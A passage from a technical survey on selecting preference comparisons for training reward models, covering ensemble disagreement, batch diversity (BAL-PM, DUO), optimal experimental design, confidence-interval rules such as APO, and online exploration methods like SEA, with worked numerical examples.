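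| Choice for each label | 1 of 16 existing comparisons, usually about different posts | 1 of 4,950 pairs of responses to one prompt |
| Labels | 4,096 from people | About 40,000 from a simulator |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Win rate of the best of 100 responses |

The Gemini Nano heads succeeded despite sharing a base model, so sharing one isn't enough to make disagreement useless. Their success doesn't show that they avoided the shared errors described in the previous section, because passive exploration used the same frozen backbone and would have suffered from many of the same errors. The experiment shows that the heads disagreed usefully about enough comparisons to beat random selection.

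**The size of the choice set** favors the 2024 experiment. If the value of a label followed a bell curve, the best of 16 would on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,950 about 3.7. The real advantage is smaller because the 4,950 pairs come from only 100 responses and the selection rule could not choose the prompt. A very large choice set also seems unnecessary. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that also trains the language model, reported large savings with only 16 responses per prompt.

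Anchoring is the most obvious improvement to the ensemble itself, and the proof for linear models shows why it could matter. However, the ordinary ensemble on BERT saved labels even though its members differed only in their random starts. The 2022 ensemble had another source of variety, since each member ignored a random half of the labels. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, ignoring a random half of the data hurt small ensembles on ordinary image data, possibly because each member lost so much training data.

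**The measure of success** may matter more than either. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, many of them mediocre. The win rate depends only on the response that the reward model ranks first out of 100, so labels that separate very good responses are especially valuable. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration both collect such labels, but their advantage could be much smaller on a test of ordinary pairs. The ranking of methods can also reverse when the labels serve another purpose. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection at building a dataset for training other models.

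This also helps explain why Thompson sampling failed in 2022 but worked in 2024, when all 100 responses answered the same prompt and the goal was to find the best one.

Infomax gives the closest comparison between the experiments because it uses the same variance formula as the 2022 test. Its strong early performance could come from a better ensemble, a larger choice set or the labels. It cannot come from choosing better responses, because the formula does not favor them.

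The simulated labels were at least as random as human ones. Two simulated labels for the same comparison agreed 62% of the time, while the researchers who collected the Reddit data agreed on 73% of a sample of comparisons. But the simulator uses a single fixed scoring function and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward heads assume, whereas people may apply different standards or change their minds about what makes a good answer. The simulator also comes from the same family as Gemini Nano, so the backbone may be better at representing the qualities the simulator scores highly than those people care about.

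Using the simulator as the judge also made improvements easier to detect, because it gave exact probabilities on the test prompts and so removed the noise of individual labels. The 2022 test could have missed a saving of half the labels because its results varied widely between seeds. A tenfold saving would have been harder to miss, but part of the difference between the two results may still come from measurement noise rather than from how well selection worked.

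No experiment here changes these factors one at a time. Rerunning the 2024 setup without the anchors would measure their contribution. To measure how much of the gain remains under the 2022 conditions, one could have the same ten heads choose among 16 existing human comparisons and then test their accuracy.

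## Removing redundant comparisons from the selected set

Projects that pay for human labels usually send out comparisons in batches, because many labelers work at once and would have to wait if the models were retrained after every answer. The rules described so far score each comparison separately, so a batch of the highest-scoring comparisons can be mostly near-copies. Clarke ran into this problem when choosing ten pairs at a time.

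Pair B from the first worked example, which has a mutual information of 0.42 bits, shows how much labeling effort is wasted on near-copies. Suppose a batch contains ten near-copies of this pair, and each of the five members makes the same prediction on all of them as it did on the original. The separate scores add up to more than 4 bits, but the ten labels together provide only 1.26 bits about which member is right. The first label provides 0.42 bits, the second adds 0.23 and the tenth adds 0.04.

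Melo and colleagues ran into this problem with the Reddit summaries. The first batch they selected by mutual information contained some posts more than once.

The direct solution is to calculate the mutual information of the whole batch, as BatchBALD does. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and 300 labels have about 10⁹⁰, so large batches need approximations. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, because of the computation involved, researchers rarely select diverse batches. BatchBALD can also pick the same point twice. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which this happens because the labels at that point are noisy and a second one still looks informative.

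### How BAL-PM scores a comparison

Melo and colleagues call their method the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling, or BAL-PM. It avoids calculating the information in a whole batch and instead adds a term for the variety of the prompts:

score = mutual information + β × entropy of the chosen prompts, including the new one.

The mutual information comes from an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. The constant β sets how much variety counts. Entropy measures this variety as how widely the chosen prompts are spread out in the language model's features, the list of numbers it produces for each prompt. Entropy is low if most of the prompts sit in a few tight clusters.

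Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts in this space, so BAL-PM estimates the entropy from nearest neighbors. For a candidate prompt x, let R be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor in the whole pool, and let n be the number of already chosen prompts that lie closer than R. The density of chosen prompts around x is roughly n divided by the volume of a ball of radius R. In d dimensions that volume grows as R^d, so a prompt in a sparse region has a large value of d log R − log n. The estimator replaces log n with the digamma function ψ, which is close to a logarithm but also works when n is zero. Leaving out constants that are the same for every candidate, the value of adding x is

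novelty = d × log R − ψ(n + 1).

Measuring R on the whole pool helps at the start, when too few prompts have been chosen to give reliable distances. It requires no labels, and because the backbone is frozen, the distances need calculating only once.

BAL-PM can update a prompt's novelty after each choice within a batch, because novelty doesn't depend on how people label the comparisons. The mutual information can be updated only after the labels arrive and the heads have been trained on them.

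#### A cluster and an isolated prompt

Suppose the pool includes three Reddit posts about a roommate who won't pay rent and one about repairing a boat engine. The three rent posts lie within each other's radius, and none of the four posts is near a chosen prompt. The features have two dimensions, β is 0.05, and R is 1.0 for each rent post and 1.5 for the boat post.

| | Mutual information | Score at the start | Score after choosing rent post 1 |
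|---|---|---|---|
| Rent post 1 | 0.30 | 0.329 | chosen |
| Rent post 2 | 0.29 | 0.319 | 0.269 |
| Rent post 3 | 0.28 | 0.309 | 0.259 |
| Boat post | 0.22 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Ranking by mutual information alone would fill a batch of three with the rent posts. BAL-PM also picks rent post 1 first, but this raises n from 0 to 1 for the other two rent posts, so ψ rises from −0.58 to 0.42 and their scores fall by 0.05. BAL-PM then picks the boat post, although the ensemble is less uncertain about it, followed by rent post 2.

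Real features have thousands of dimensions. Distance then matters much more than the number of chosen neighbors, and the novelty term mainly favors prompts from sparse parts of the pool.

#### How the balance changes

Although β stays the same, the novelty term should affect the ranking less as labels accumulate, and mutual information should affect it more. BAL-PM tends to select the isolated prompts early, and the remaining ones differ less in novelty. Each additional neighbor also raises ψ by less, from 1 for the first to 0.1 for the tenth. Relying more on mutual information later makes sense for an ensemble, because its uncertainty estimates are least reliable when it has been trained on few labels.

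Results for rules that use only one of the two ideas fit this pattern. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selected comparisons in batches of 50 from Anthropic's dialogue data. A rule that spread the comparisons out without using any labels did well early but improved little after that. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but finished about level with the paper's own method, which performed best in the test.

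### Results on the 2022 data

The summaries are the same ones Gleave and Irving used in their unsuccessful test, divided in the same way. The 2,284 comparisons of news summaries only test whether the reward model still works on a different kind of text, and none of their labels are available for training.

Melo and colleagues compared BAL-PM with random selection, selection by mutual information alone, and three rules that add random noise to the mutual information before picking the top comparisons. The noise gives lower-ranked comparisons a chance of being selected, which makes a batch more varied with almost no extra computation.

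To match random selection's performance, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and about 68% fewer on news summaries. It also did better than the three rules with added noise. A 33% reduction would cut 500 hours of labeling to about 335.

Selecting by mutual information alone, which is BAL-PM with β set to zero, did not beat random selection on Reddit posts, so the reduction in labels there depends on the diversity term. On news articles, mutual information alone also helped, so the role of the diversity term is less clear.

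Several things changed between the two experiments:

| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 417 million parameters in the main test | 7 billion in most tests |
| Ensemble | Every layer fine-tuned for each member | Small heads on a frozen backbone |
| Candidates | 16 random comparisons for each choice | The whole pool, in batches |
| Selection rule | Variance across members, among others | Mutual information plus prompt entropy |
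| Measure | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |

The run with β set to zero had the larger base model, the frozen backbone and the finer measure, so those changes alone were not enough to beat random selection. But BAL-PM may partly be solving a redundancy problem that hardly arose in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, which made each choice from a fresh set of 16 candidates.

The change of measure also matters. Log-likelihood is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. If the predicted probability of the response people chose rises from 0.55 to 0.75, the log-likelihood for the comparison improves from −0.60 to −0.29, but accuracy stays the same because the probability was already above 0.5. Log-likelihood can therefore reflect improvements too small to change accuracy. A saving of a third by this measure doesn't contradict the 2022 finding or imply that the reward model would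 pick the better summary more often.

#### Limits of the method

Melo and colleagues point out that BAL-PM depends on the features of its base model. If two prompts have similar features but call for quite different judgements, labelling one makes the other look less useful than it is. Conversely, a garbled post may score highly for novelty because its features are far from all the others, even though labelling it would teach the reward model very little.

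Melo and colleagues also didn't use their reward model to train a language model, so the effect of their selection on the final responses is unknown. In the control tasks that Zhou and Biyik studied, clear differences between reward models nearly disappeared in the agents trained on them.

### Smaller batches

The simplest way to reduce redundancy is to retrain more often, using smaller batches. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a larger reward model in place of human labelers. Across batch sizes from 125 to 1,000 comparisons, smaller batches gave better results. Retraining took a few minutes with 10,000 labels because it updated only a small network on top of fixed features.

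BatchBALD, one of the eight rules, was less stable and performed worse than two rules from optimal experimental design, which score a whole batch with a determinant. Correcting for redundancy is therefore not enough if the underlying uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

Smaller batches may also explain part of the success of more elaborate methods. In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with an ensemble of three reward models. Their method selects comparisons on which the models disagree, groups similar ones, and keeps one from each group. The number of groups depends on the data, so a batch is often smaller than planned and the labels last longer into training. To check whether this explained the improvement, they also spread out the labels for the competing methods on the four-legged Quadruped robot. All of those methods improved, but DUO remained ahead.

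### Which differences should count

BAL-PM measures novelty using only the prompts, so two comparisons with the same prompt count as equally novel even if one pair of responses differs in accuracy and the other only in tone. Melikidze and colleagues handle repeated prompts more simply, by selecting exactly one pair of responses for each prompt in a batch. This prevents duplicate prompts, but a batch can still contain thirty similar ones.

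DUO compares pairs of clips by the reward model's predictions. For each pair, it lists the difference in predicted reward at every moment, then groups pairs with similar lists. Feng and colleagues chose this measure because clips can look very different and still be equally bad, and the agent learns little from a varied set of bad clips. Removing the diversity filter made the results worse, as did removing either of the other two parts of the method, which favor uncertain comparisons and clips that the current agent is likely to produce. On a door-opening task, DUO needed about 2,760 labels, while the other methods used almost all the labels they were allowed to reach similar final performance.

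They also ran a small test in which one person gave 150 labels to DUO and 150 to PEBBLE, the earlier method DUO builds on. The aim was to teach Quadruped to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly managed to stand. The test provides little evidence because it involved only one person and one task, and it doesn't separate the effect of the diversity filter from that of the rest of DUO.

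Grouping by predicted rewards has a drawback for language models. If every reward model in the ensemble overrates long answers, a long wrong answer and a long correct one may get similar predictions and end up in the same group, so only one of them reaches a labeler. Grouping by prompt features avoids this problem because those features don't depend on the reward models' predictions.

Another option is to compare the responses themselves. *AMPO* (2025) groups responses by their features and takes the lowest-rated one from each group as a negative example for training, so an uncommon type of bad response is represented even when most are of another type. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which works with DPO, favors pairs of responses unlike those that people have already labeled.

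### Choosing how much diversity to use

Every method that trades uncertainty against variety needs a setting for the balance, like β in BAL-PM. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues that choosing this setting is impractical for methods that add noise or variety by a rule of thumb, because the best value differs between datasets and a project that buys its labels only once cannot try several. Earlier work had recommended a single default noise level, but the paper's experiments did not support using it everywhere.

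*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) generated 200 artificial reward functions for each of several robotics tasks, used 100 of them to tune its main method and tested on the other 100. Each test consisted of ten batches of ten comparisons. The tuned method, which *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes in detail, uses determinants to favor batches that are informative and varied. It ranked first, and taking only the most informative comparisons did significantly worse than the better methods for choosing varied batches. A language project could tune β in the same way with a preference simulator, although the best value for the simulator might not be the best for people.

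Random acceptance keeps a batch varied with less computation. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) used it to choose prompts for tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. A small model predicts how much each prompt would change the image model. SPROUT then goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt with a probability that rises with this prediction but is never zero. Taking only the prompts with the highest predictions would concentrate each batch on a narrow range. SPROUT reached the final score of random prompt selection with about 44% as many training iterations. An automatic scorer judged the images, so this saved computation, not human labels.

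## Selecting comparisons by optimal experimental design

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from a handful of trained models. If the reward model is simple enough, a formula can give much the same information without training extra models. Statisticians have long used such formulas to decide which measurements to take, which they call optimal experimental design. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied them to reward models in *Active Reward Modeling*, the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*. The two design rules that did better than BatchBALD come from this paper.

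### What one label adds to a linear reward head

A linear reward head on a frozen backbone scores a response y to a prompt x as θ · φ(x, y), a weighted sum of the features φ(x, y) that the backbone outputs. For a comparison between responses y and y′, the difference in features is z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The predicted margin between their scores is θ · z, and the predicted probability that y is preferred is p = sigmoid(θ · z). Liu and colleagues point out that fitting this head is ordinary logistic regression on the differences z.

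The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of labels determines θ:

H = the sum over labeled comparisons of w z zᵀ, where w = p(1 − p).

With many labels, the error in the estimate of θ has a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. The factor w, which also appeared in Mussmann and Liang's formula for least confidence, is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted margin. It is 0.25 for a predicted tie and close to zero when the answer is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a nearly certain answer to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result provides little information about either player.

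A D-optimal design makes the determinant of H as large as possible. The plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det H, so a larger determinant leaves fewer of them. One more label changes H to H + w z zᵀ, and a standard identity gives

det(H + w z zᵀ) = det H × (1 + w zᵀH⁻¹z).

The log-determinant therefore grows by log(1 + w zᵀH⁻¹z). This increase is large when the answer is hard to predict (high w) and earlier labels hardly cover the direction z (high zᵀH⁻¹z). The Sherman-Morrison formula updates H⁻¹ after every label with little computation. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course teaches the formula together with D-optimal design.

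Suppose the head has two features and earlier labels have produced H = diag(10, 1), so we have ten times as much information about the first weight as about the second. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Feature difference z | Margin | w | zᵀH⁻¹z | Growth of log-determinant | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | log 1.25 = 0.223 | 0.043 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0.045 | 1 | log 1.045 = 0.044 | 0.0047 |
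| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | log 1.025 = 0.025 | 0.0060 |

At a margin of zero, a pair that differs in the second feature is worth about nine times as much as a pair that differs in the first. Even at a margin of 3, where the head gives one answer a 95% probability, the second-feature pair is worth more than a first-feature pair at a margin of zero. Least confidence would choose the first-feature pair because it depends only on the margin.

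The formula also gives lower scores to near-copies of pairs that have already been labeled. The first label on the (0, 1) pair at zero margin adds log 1.25 and changes H to diag(10, 1.25), so a second such label adds only log 1.2. After 36 such labels, H is diag(10, 10), and a zero-margin label adds the same amount in either direction.

If two responses are almost identical, z is close to zero and the label adds almost nothing, even though the odds are about 50/50, so near-ties don't always rank highest. With a single feature, a bigger difference raises both z² and the margin, and the larger margin lowers w. The product w z² peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where p is 0.92. This fits the advice of Shen and colleagues to combine varied features with moderate differences in reward.

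### How the formula replaces ensemble variance

If an ensemble consists of many reward heads drawn from a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, the variance of the margins they predict for a comparison is zᵀH⁻¹z. *RewardUQ* also used a matrix of this kind to estimate uncertainty for the Bayesian linear head.

Ensemble disagreement, however, is the variance of the predicted probabilities. A small change in the margin changes the probability by w times as much, so if the members are fairly close together,

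variance of the probabilities ≈ w² × zᵀH⁻¹z,

mutual information ≈ ½ × w × zᵀH⁻¹z (in natural-log units).

The growth of the log-determinant is about twice the mutual information, so D-optimal selection and selection by mutual information should choose similar comparisons. Shen and colleagues make the same connection through the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, which depends on the log-determinant of its covariance. Disagreement has an extra factor of w, which lowers the scores of pairs with a predictable answer. In the last column of the table, which gives the variance across sampled heads, the tie in the first feature ranks above the pair with a margin of 3.

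### Eight rules on three language models

Shen and colleagues trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, on features from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. The design rules used the output of the network's last hidden layer as their features. At each step, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. Every rule chose from a random 20,000 of these pairs.

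Each rule uses a different part of the formula, or none of it:

- **D-optimal:** maximizes the determinant of the information in the new batch.
- **Past-aware D-optimal:** does the same but adds the information from earlier labels.
- **Determinant without w:** looks for varied feature differences and ignores the predictions.
- **Entropy:** applies least confidence and ignores the features.
- **Maximum difference:** picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in score.
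- **Coreset:** looks for a small set of comparisons that would train nearly the same model as the whole pool.
- **BatchBALD:** uses several sampled models, which makes it the closest rival to an ensemble.
- **Random selection.**

The reward models then ranked 500 responses to each test prompt. Shen and colleagues measured how well each ranking matched the one from the larger reward model that had supplied the labels, and how highly the larger model scored the top response. Both D-optimal rules beat the other six on both measures and varied less across five seeds. The paper shows the savings as learning curves and gives no percentage. Doubling the width of the network or the number of prompts per step made little difference.

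The rules in the list that left out either w or the features gave worse results, so both parts of the formula contributed. The advantage of small batches was clearest for the two D-optimal rules, and the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

Finding the exact best 500 of 20,000 comparisons would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues approximate how much each candidate contributes to the determinant of the whole pool and take the top ones. For the D-optimal rules, this means ranking candidates by w zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information matrix of all the candidates. Ten near-copies in the pool lower one another's scores because they all contribute to M. But choosing one doesn't further lower the scores of the other nine, so the batch has less protection against redundancy than the example with H = diag(10, 1) suggests.

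#### Comparing responses to different prompts

In another experiment, the selection rules could pair responses to different prompts. A labeler would judge whether one response answers its prompt better than the other answers its own. This made labeling more efficient in most cases, and the entropy rule improved the most. The tests still measured ranking of responses to a single prompt, so labels from cross-prompt comparisons helped with the ordinary task.

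The size of z may explain why entropy gained most. Responses to the same prompt that have equal scores are often similar, so a rule based only on ties selects many pairs with almost no difference in features. Responses to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many ways. The number of candidate pairs doesn't explain the gain, because it was again 20,000.

The result may not carry over to human labelers. Shen and colleagues note that comparisons across prompts make sense if people judge every response on one common scale, and that a small rewording of a prompt should leave its responses comparable. Responses to unrelated prompts are harder to compare, and two labelers could easily disagree about whether a polite refusal to explain lock-picking is better than a good pasta recipe. The simulated labeler is a reward model that scores every response, so it can always produce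 a label. But if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its labels across prompts may partly reflect arbitrary offsets between the scores for different prompts.

### Choosing the widest confidence interval

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that labeling randomly chosen prompts can leave a lasting error. Its example has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are α × (0.5, 0.87), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

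If a project labels 100 of 10,000 such prompts at random, it will probably miss the exception, and the labels will contain no information about the second weight. If all the labels favor the first response and the length of θ is limited to α, the best fit is θ = (α, 0). The predicted margin on the exceptional prompt is then −α/2, so the reward model picks the wrong response. Das and colleagues choose α so large that labelers almost always pick the better response. With these numbers, the reward model fails in this way with a probability of at least 98%.

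The proof measures loss on the worst prompt, but in the example the reward model is right about the other 9,999 prompts, so its average accuracy is nearly perfect. The example matters most if rare prompts are important, as they can be in safety work.

Their method, active preference optimization (APO), searches all prompts and picks the pair with the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is proportional to the width of the confidence interval for the margin. They prove that the loss on the worst prompt then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T labels, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many labels. The bound also grows with √κ, where κ is 1/w for the most one-sided comparison the model allows. κ is 22 at a margin of 3 but about 22,000 at a margin of 10, so the guarantee can be very loose.

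APO ignores how predictable the next answer is. In the example with H = diag(10, 1), the (0, 1) pair has a width of 1 whether its margin is 0 or 3. The version that Das and colleagues used in their experiments also leaves w out of H to save computation. Its choices depend only on the features, so with a frozen backbone a project could choose every comparison before labeling any. This version also doesn't update H within a batch, so it can select near-copies in the same batch.

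Das and colleagues first tested APO on film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier as the source of labels. A reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 comparisons that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. APO therefore needed only an eighth as many labels, on a task where the reward depends only on positive sentiment.

They then used Gemma 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, with 2,000 labels for each method. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored responses from the model tuned on APO's chosen pairs higher than those from the model tuned on randomly chosen pairs 60% of the time. But the researchers had built the training pool to show the value of careful selection. They sorted pairs by the gap in reward between the two responses and made 4,500 of the 8,000 training pairs near-ties, a larger share than in the original data. They expected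 random selection to do badly on this pool, so the result probably overstates the gain on an ordinary one.

### The case for labeling near-ties

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that interval width is the wrong criterion if the goal is to predict which response people prefer. Suppose the head predicts a margin of 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another, giving intervals of 0.5 to 3.5 and −0.3 to 0.5. APO would label the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the whole interval is positive and the preferred response is already clear. The second pair's interval includes zero, so its preferred response is still uncertain.

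The paper's greedy rule picks the comparison with the largest value of

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |predicted margin|.

This is −0.5 for the pair with the clear answer and 0.3 for the near-tie. The rule uses uncertainty, as APO does, and favors small margins, as least confidence does.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose there are d kinds of comparison with no features in common, and all have a true margin of 1 except one, which has a small margin ε. Determining which response is better at a margin of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. A rule based on width spreads labels almost evenly over all d kinds until the hardest is resolved, which takes about d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labeling each kind once its answer is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 labels for the width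 rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The paper's general theorem covers a more complicated algorithm that works in rounds. Its label requirement depends mainly on

ρ = the smallest achievable value of [the largest zᵀH⁻¹z / margin² over all comparisons],

where the algorithm can choose how to divide its labels among the comparisons and H is the information per label. This makes the bound instance-dependent: it is low for a problem with few near-ties and high for one with many. The paper also proves a lower bound for any method that reliably gets every comparison right, and the two match in their main term up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest true margin. One practical drawback is that the algorithm has to collect a fresh label for every comparison it has used before fitting the final model, because its confidence intervals are only valid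 if earlier answers did not influence the choice of comparisons.

The paper describes its guarantee as the first of its kind for this setting. For a related problem, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* by Ji, He and Gu (2024) had already given a bound on the number of queries that depends on the smallest gap between responses.

#### Tests against the older rules

The greedy rule's lead on Anthropic's dialogue data, described in the previous section, was measured over 50 runs with a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 features. The experiment compared it with random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, a D-optimal rule and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and picks the first one whose answer is still uncertain.

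A second experiment tested whether the reward models chose better responses. Qwen2.5-7B generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and two larger reward models scored the selections. The greedy rule had a higher average score than all five alternatives at three labeling budgets and with both scoring models. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over the D-optimal rule, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Much of the benefit of labeling near-ties may therefore come from correctly ranking responses of similar quality, which improves the chosen response only slightly.

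Uncertainty sampling, which picks near-ties, did poorly on artificial data with 60 easy comparisons that pointed in many directions and 40 hard ones that shared one extra direction. It used its labels on the hard comparisons and left the intervals for many easy ones wide. The test counted a comparison as settled when its interval excluded zero. After 20,000 labels, uncertainty sampling had settled far fewer comparisons than any other method. The paper's round-based algorithm settled the most, but it was designed to make intervals exclude zero.

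The results for D-optimal selection are less favorable here than in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The two papers used different models, labels and measures, so they don't establish which rule is better in general. The right choice also depends on how the labels will be used, and there is evidence for the opposite policy of labeling pairs with large quality gaps.

### When the features are not fixed

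All of these formulas hold the features fixed and measure only the information a label provides about the last layer. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole reward model end to end. The feature differences of old comparisons then change with every update, so a matrix H computed before the update no longer describes what the model has learned from the labels. H also leaves out everything the backbone could learn from a label. *ActiveDPO* criticizes earlier selection methods for relying on such linear reward functions.

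Shen and colleagues relax the assumption a little in their experiments. They keep the language model frozen, but the small network on top of it learns new features from the labels and is retrained after every batch. They suspect that the formulas work because the language model's features are already close to linear in the reward, and they warn that the method depends on those features being informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also freezes the backbone, partly because fine-tuning can distort pretrained features.

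When there are more features than labels, some directions in feature space have no data. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so after 1,000 labels at least 3,096 directions have none. H then has no inverse unless the developer adds a constant to its diagonal, and if z lies in those directions, zᵀH⁻¹z depends only on that constant and the length of z. Shen and colleagues use 64 features, which largely avoids this problem.

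The weight w also depends on the current predictions. Before training, every prediction is 0.5, so the rule selects comparisons by their features alone. Later, if the head wrongly predicts a margin of 3 for a pair that people find equal, w is 0.045 instead of 0.25, and the formula undervalues the label by a factor of more than five.

A missing feature is more serious. Suppose the features don't encode whether a cited source exists, and labelers consistently reject answers with invented sources. No setting of θ can represent this preference. H still grows with every label, whether or not the labels match the model's predictions, so the computed uncertainty keeps falling while the errors remain. Small reward heads on one frozen backbone have the same problem.

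For nonlinear models, Das and colleagues replace the width with the largest disagreement between any two preference functions that fit the labels reasonably well. They prove a similar 1/√T guarantee for this version but ran experiments only with the linear one. Nobody can search through all the well-fitting functions for a large neural network. An ensemble is a practical substitute that compares a few of them, but it can miss the two that disagree most.

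## Generating uncertain responses during online training

A selection rule can only choose among responses that a model has already written. If a language model writes its best answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 100 candidates contains that answer about 1% of the time, and no uncertainty estimate can help select it the other 99% of the time. During online training, developers can also change what the model writes while the labels are still coming in.

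*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary online training doesn't always solve this problem. The proof concerns online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses, a labeler compares them and DPO updates the model. Its example has only two possible responses, and the reference model rarely writes the better one. In this example, there is a fixed chance that every model produced during training stays well short of the best possible model until the number of labels passes ½ × e^(1/(8β)), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This threshold is about 6 labels when β is 0.05 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01.

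A weak penalty makes the problem worse because it allows the best model to differ greatly from the reference model. At a β of 0.01, a reward advantage of only 0.125 multiplies the odds of a response by e^12.5, or about 268,000. A response that the reference model almost never writes can therefore be the one that a fully trained model should usually write.

### Thompson sampling while the language model learns

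Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, combined an ensemble of reward heads with online training. Their system, SEA, has 20 small heads on a frozen model with 400 million parameters, which is separate from the language model that writes the responses. A penalty anchors each head to its starting weights, as in the Gemini Nano experiment. For each prompt, SEA works as follows:

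1. The current language model writes 20 responses.
2. SEA draws one head at random and takes the response that this head scores highest.
3. It computes how much the heads disagree about each comparison between that response and another one, and picks the comparison with the largest variance in predicted probability.
4. A labeler picks the better response.
5. The heads train on random batches of all the labels so far, and the language model trains on the new comparison with DPO.

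In practice, SEA handles 128 prompts at a time.

After about the first 1,000 comparisons, randomly drawn heads replace the labeler for about 30% of the comparisons that train the language model. The heads themselves train only on the labeler's labels. Training on one head's choices makes the language model more likely to write responses that head scores highly, even if the other heads disagree. Later sets of 20 candidates should then contain more responses that at least one head scores very highly. Using only the labeler's labels would tend to average out these differences between heads.

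#### Models, baselines and savings

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the preference simulator, and each run could use up to 50,000 labels. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and measured how often the simulator preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries.

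"Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs" compares SEA with offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, and with ordinary online DPO, which compares random responses from the current model. It also compares SEA with reimplementations of two methods that explore without an ensemble. APL selects comparisons using DPO's implicit reward. XPO, which Xie and colleagues proposed, adds an optimism term to the DPO loss.

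SEA had the highest win rates at all three model sizes. It needed only a fifth to a half as many labels as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rate. APL saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a small improvement at 1 billion parameters and did worse than ordinary online DPO at the larger sizes.

This simulator always chose the response that it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. That favors a rule based on disagreement, because the label for an uncertain comparison is never random. In a further test with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler, the learning curves were more erratic. SEA still did best, but APL and XPO swapped ranks. XPO finished ahead of ordinary online DPO, while APL learned quickly and then fell behind it.

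Liu and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter model with parts of SEA removed. Using the heads to select comparisons beat random selection even when the heads supplied no labels for the language model, and adding their labels improved the results further. In another version, Liu and colleagues trained only the heads, as in the Gemini Nano experiment, and used them to pick the best of several responses from a fixed language model. This version stopped improving once the heads had converged, which they attribute to the limits of the fixed model.

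### Finding the best response or learning the reward everywhere

The choice in step 3 depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a language model has written four summaries of a post, and an ensemble of two heads scores them:

| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Head 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The heads disagree most about C and D. Head 1 gives C a 98% chance of being preferred to D, and head 2 gives it 12%. A rule based only on uncertainty therefore sends C and D to a labeler. The label would improve the reward model's scores for weaker summaries, which matters to a developer who plans to use the model to filter out bad summaries. It would do little to settle which summary is best, since both heads already rank A and B highest.

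Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, the only two summaries that either head ranks first. If SEA's rule draws head 1, it picks A and compares it with C, because that pair has the highest variance (0.015, compared with 0.005 for A and D and 0.002 for A and B). If it draws head 2, it compares B with C. In both cases, the labeler sees one summary that may be the best and another whose reward relative to it is uncertain.

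Liu and colleagues connect these rules to two ways of collecting labels. When ChatGPT asks a user which of two responses is better, both should be good, because the user has come for an answer. Showing a paid labeler a poor response harms no one, and only the quality of the final model matters.

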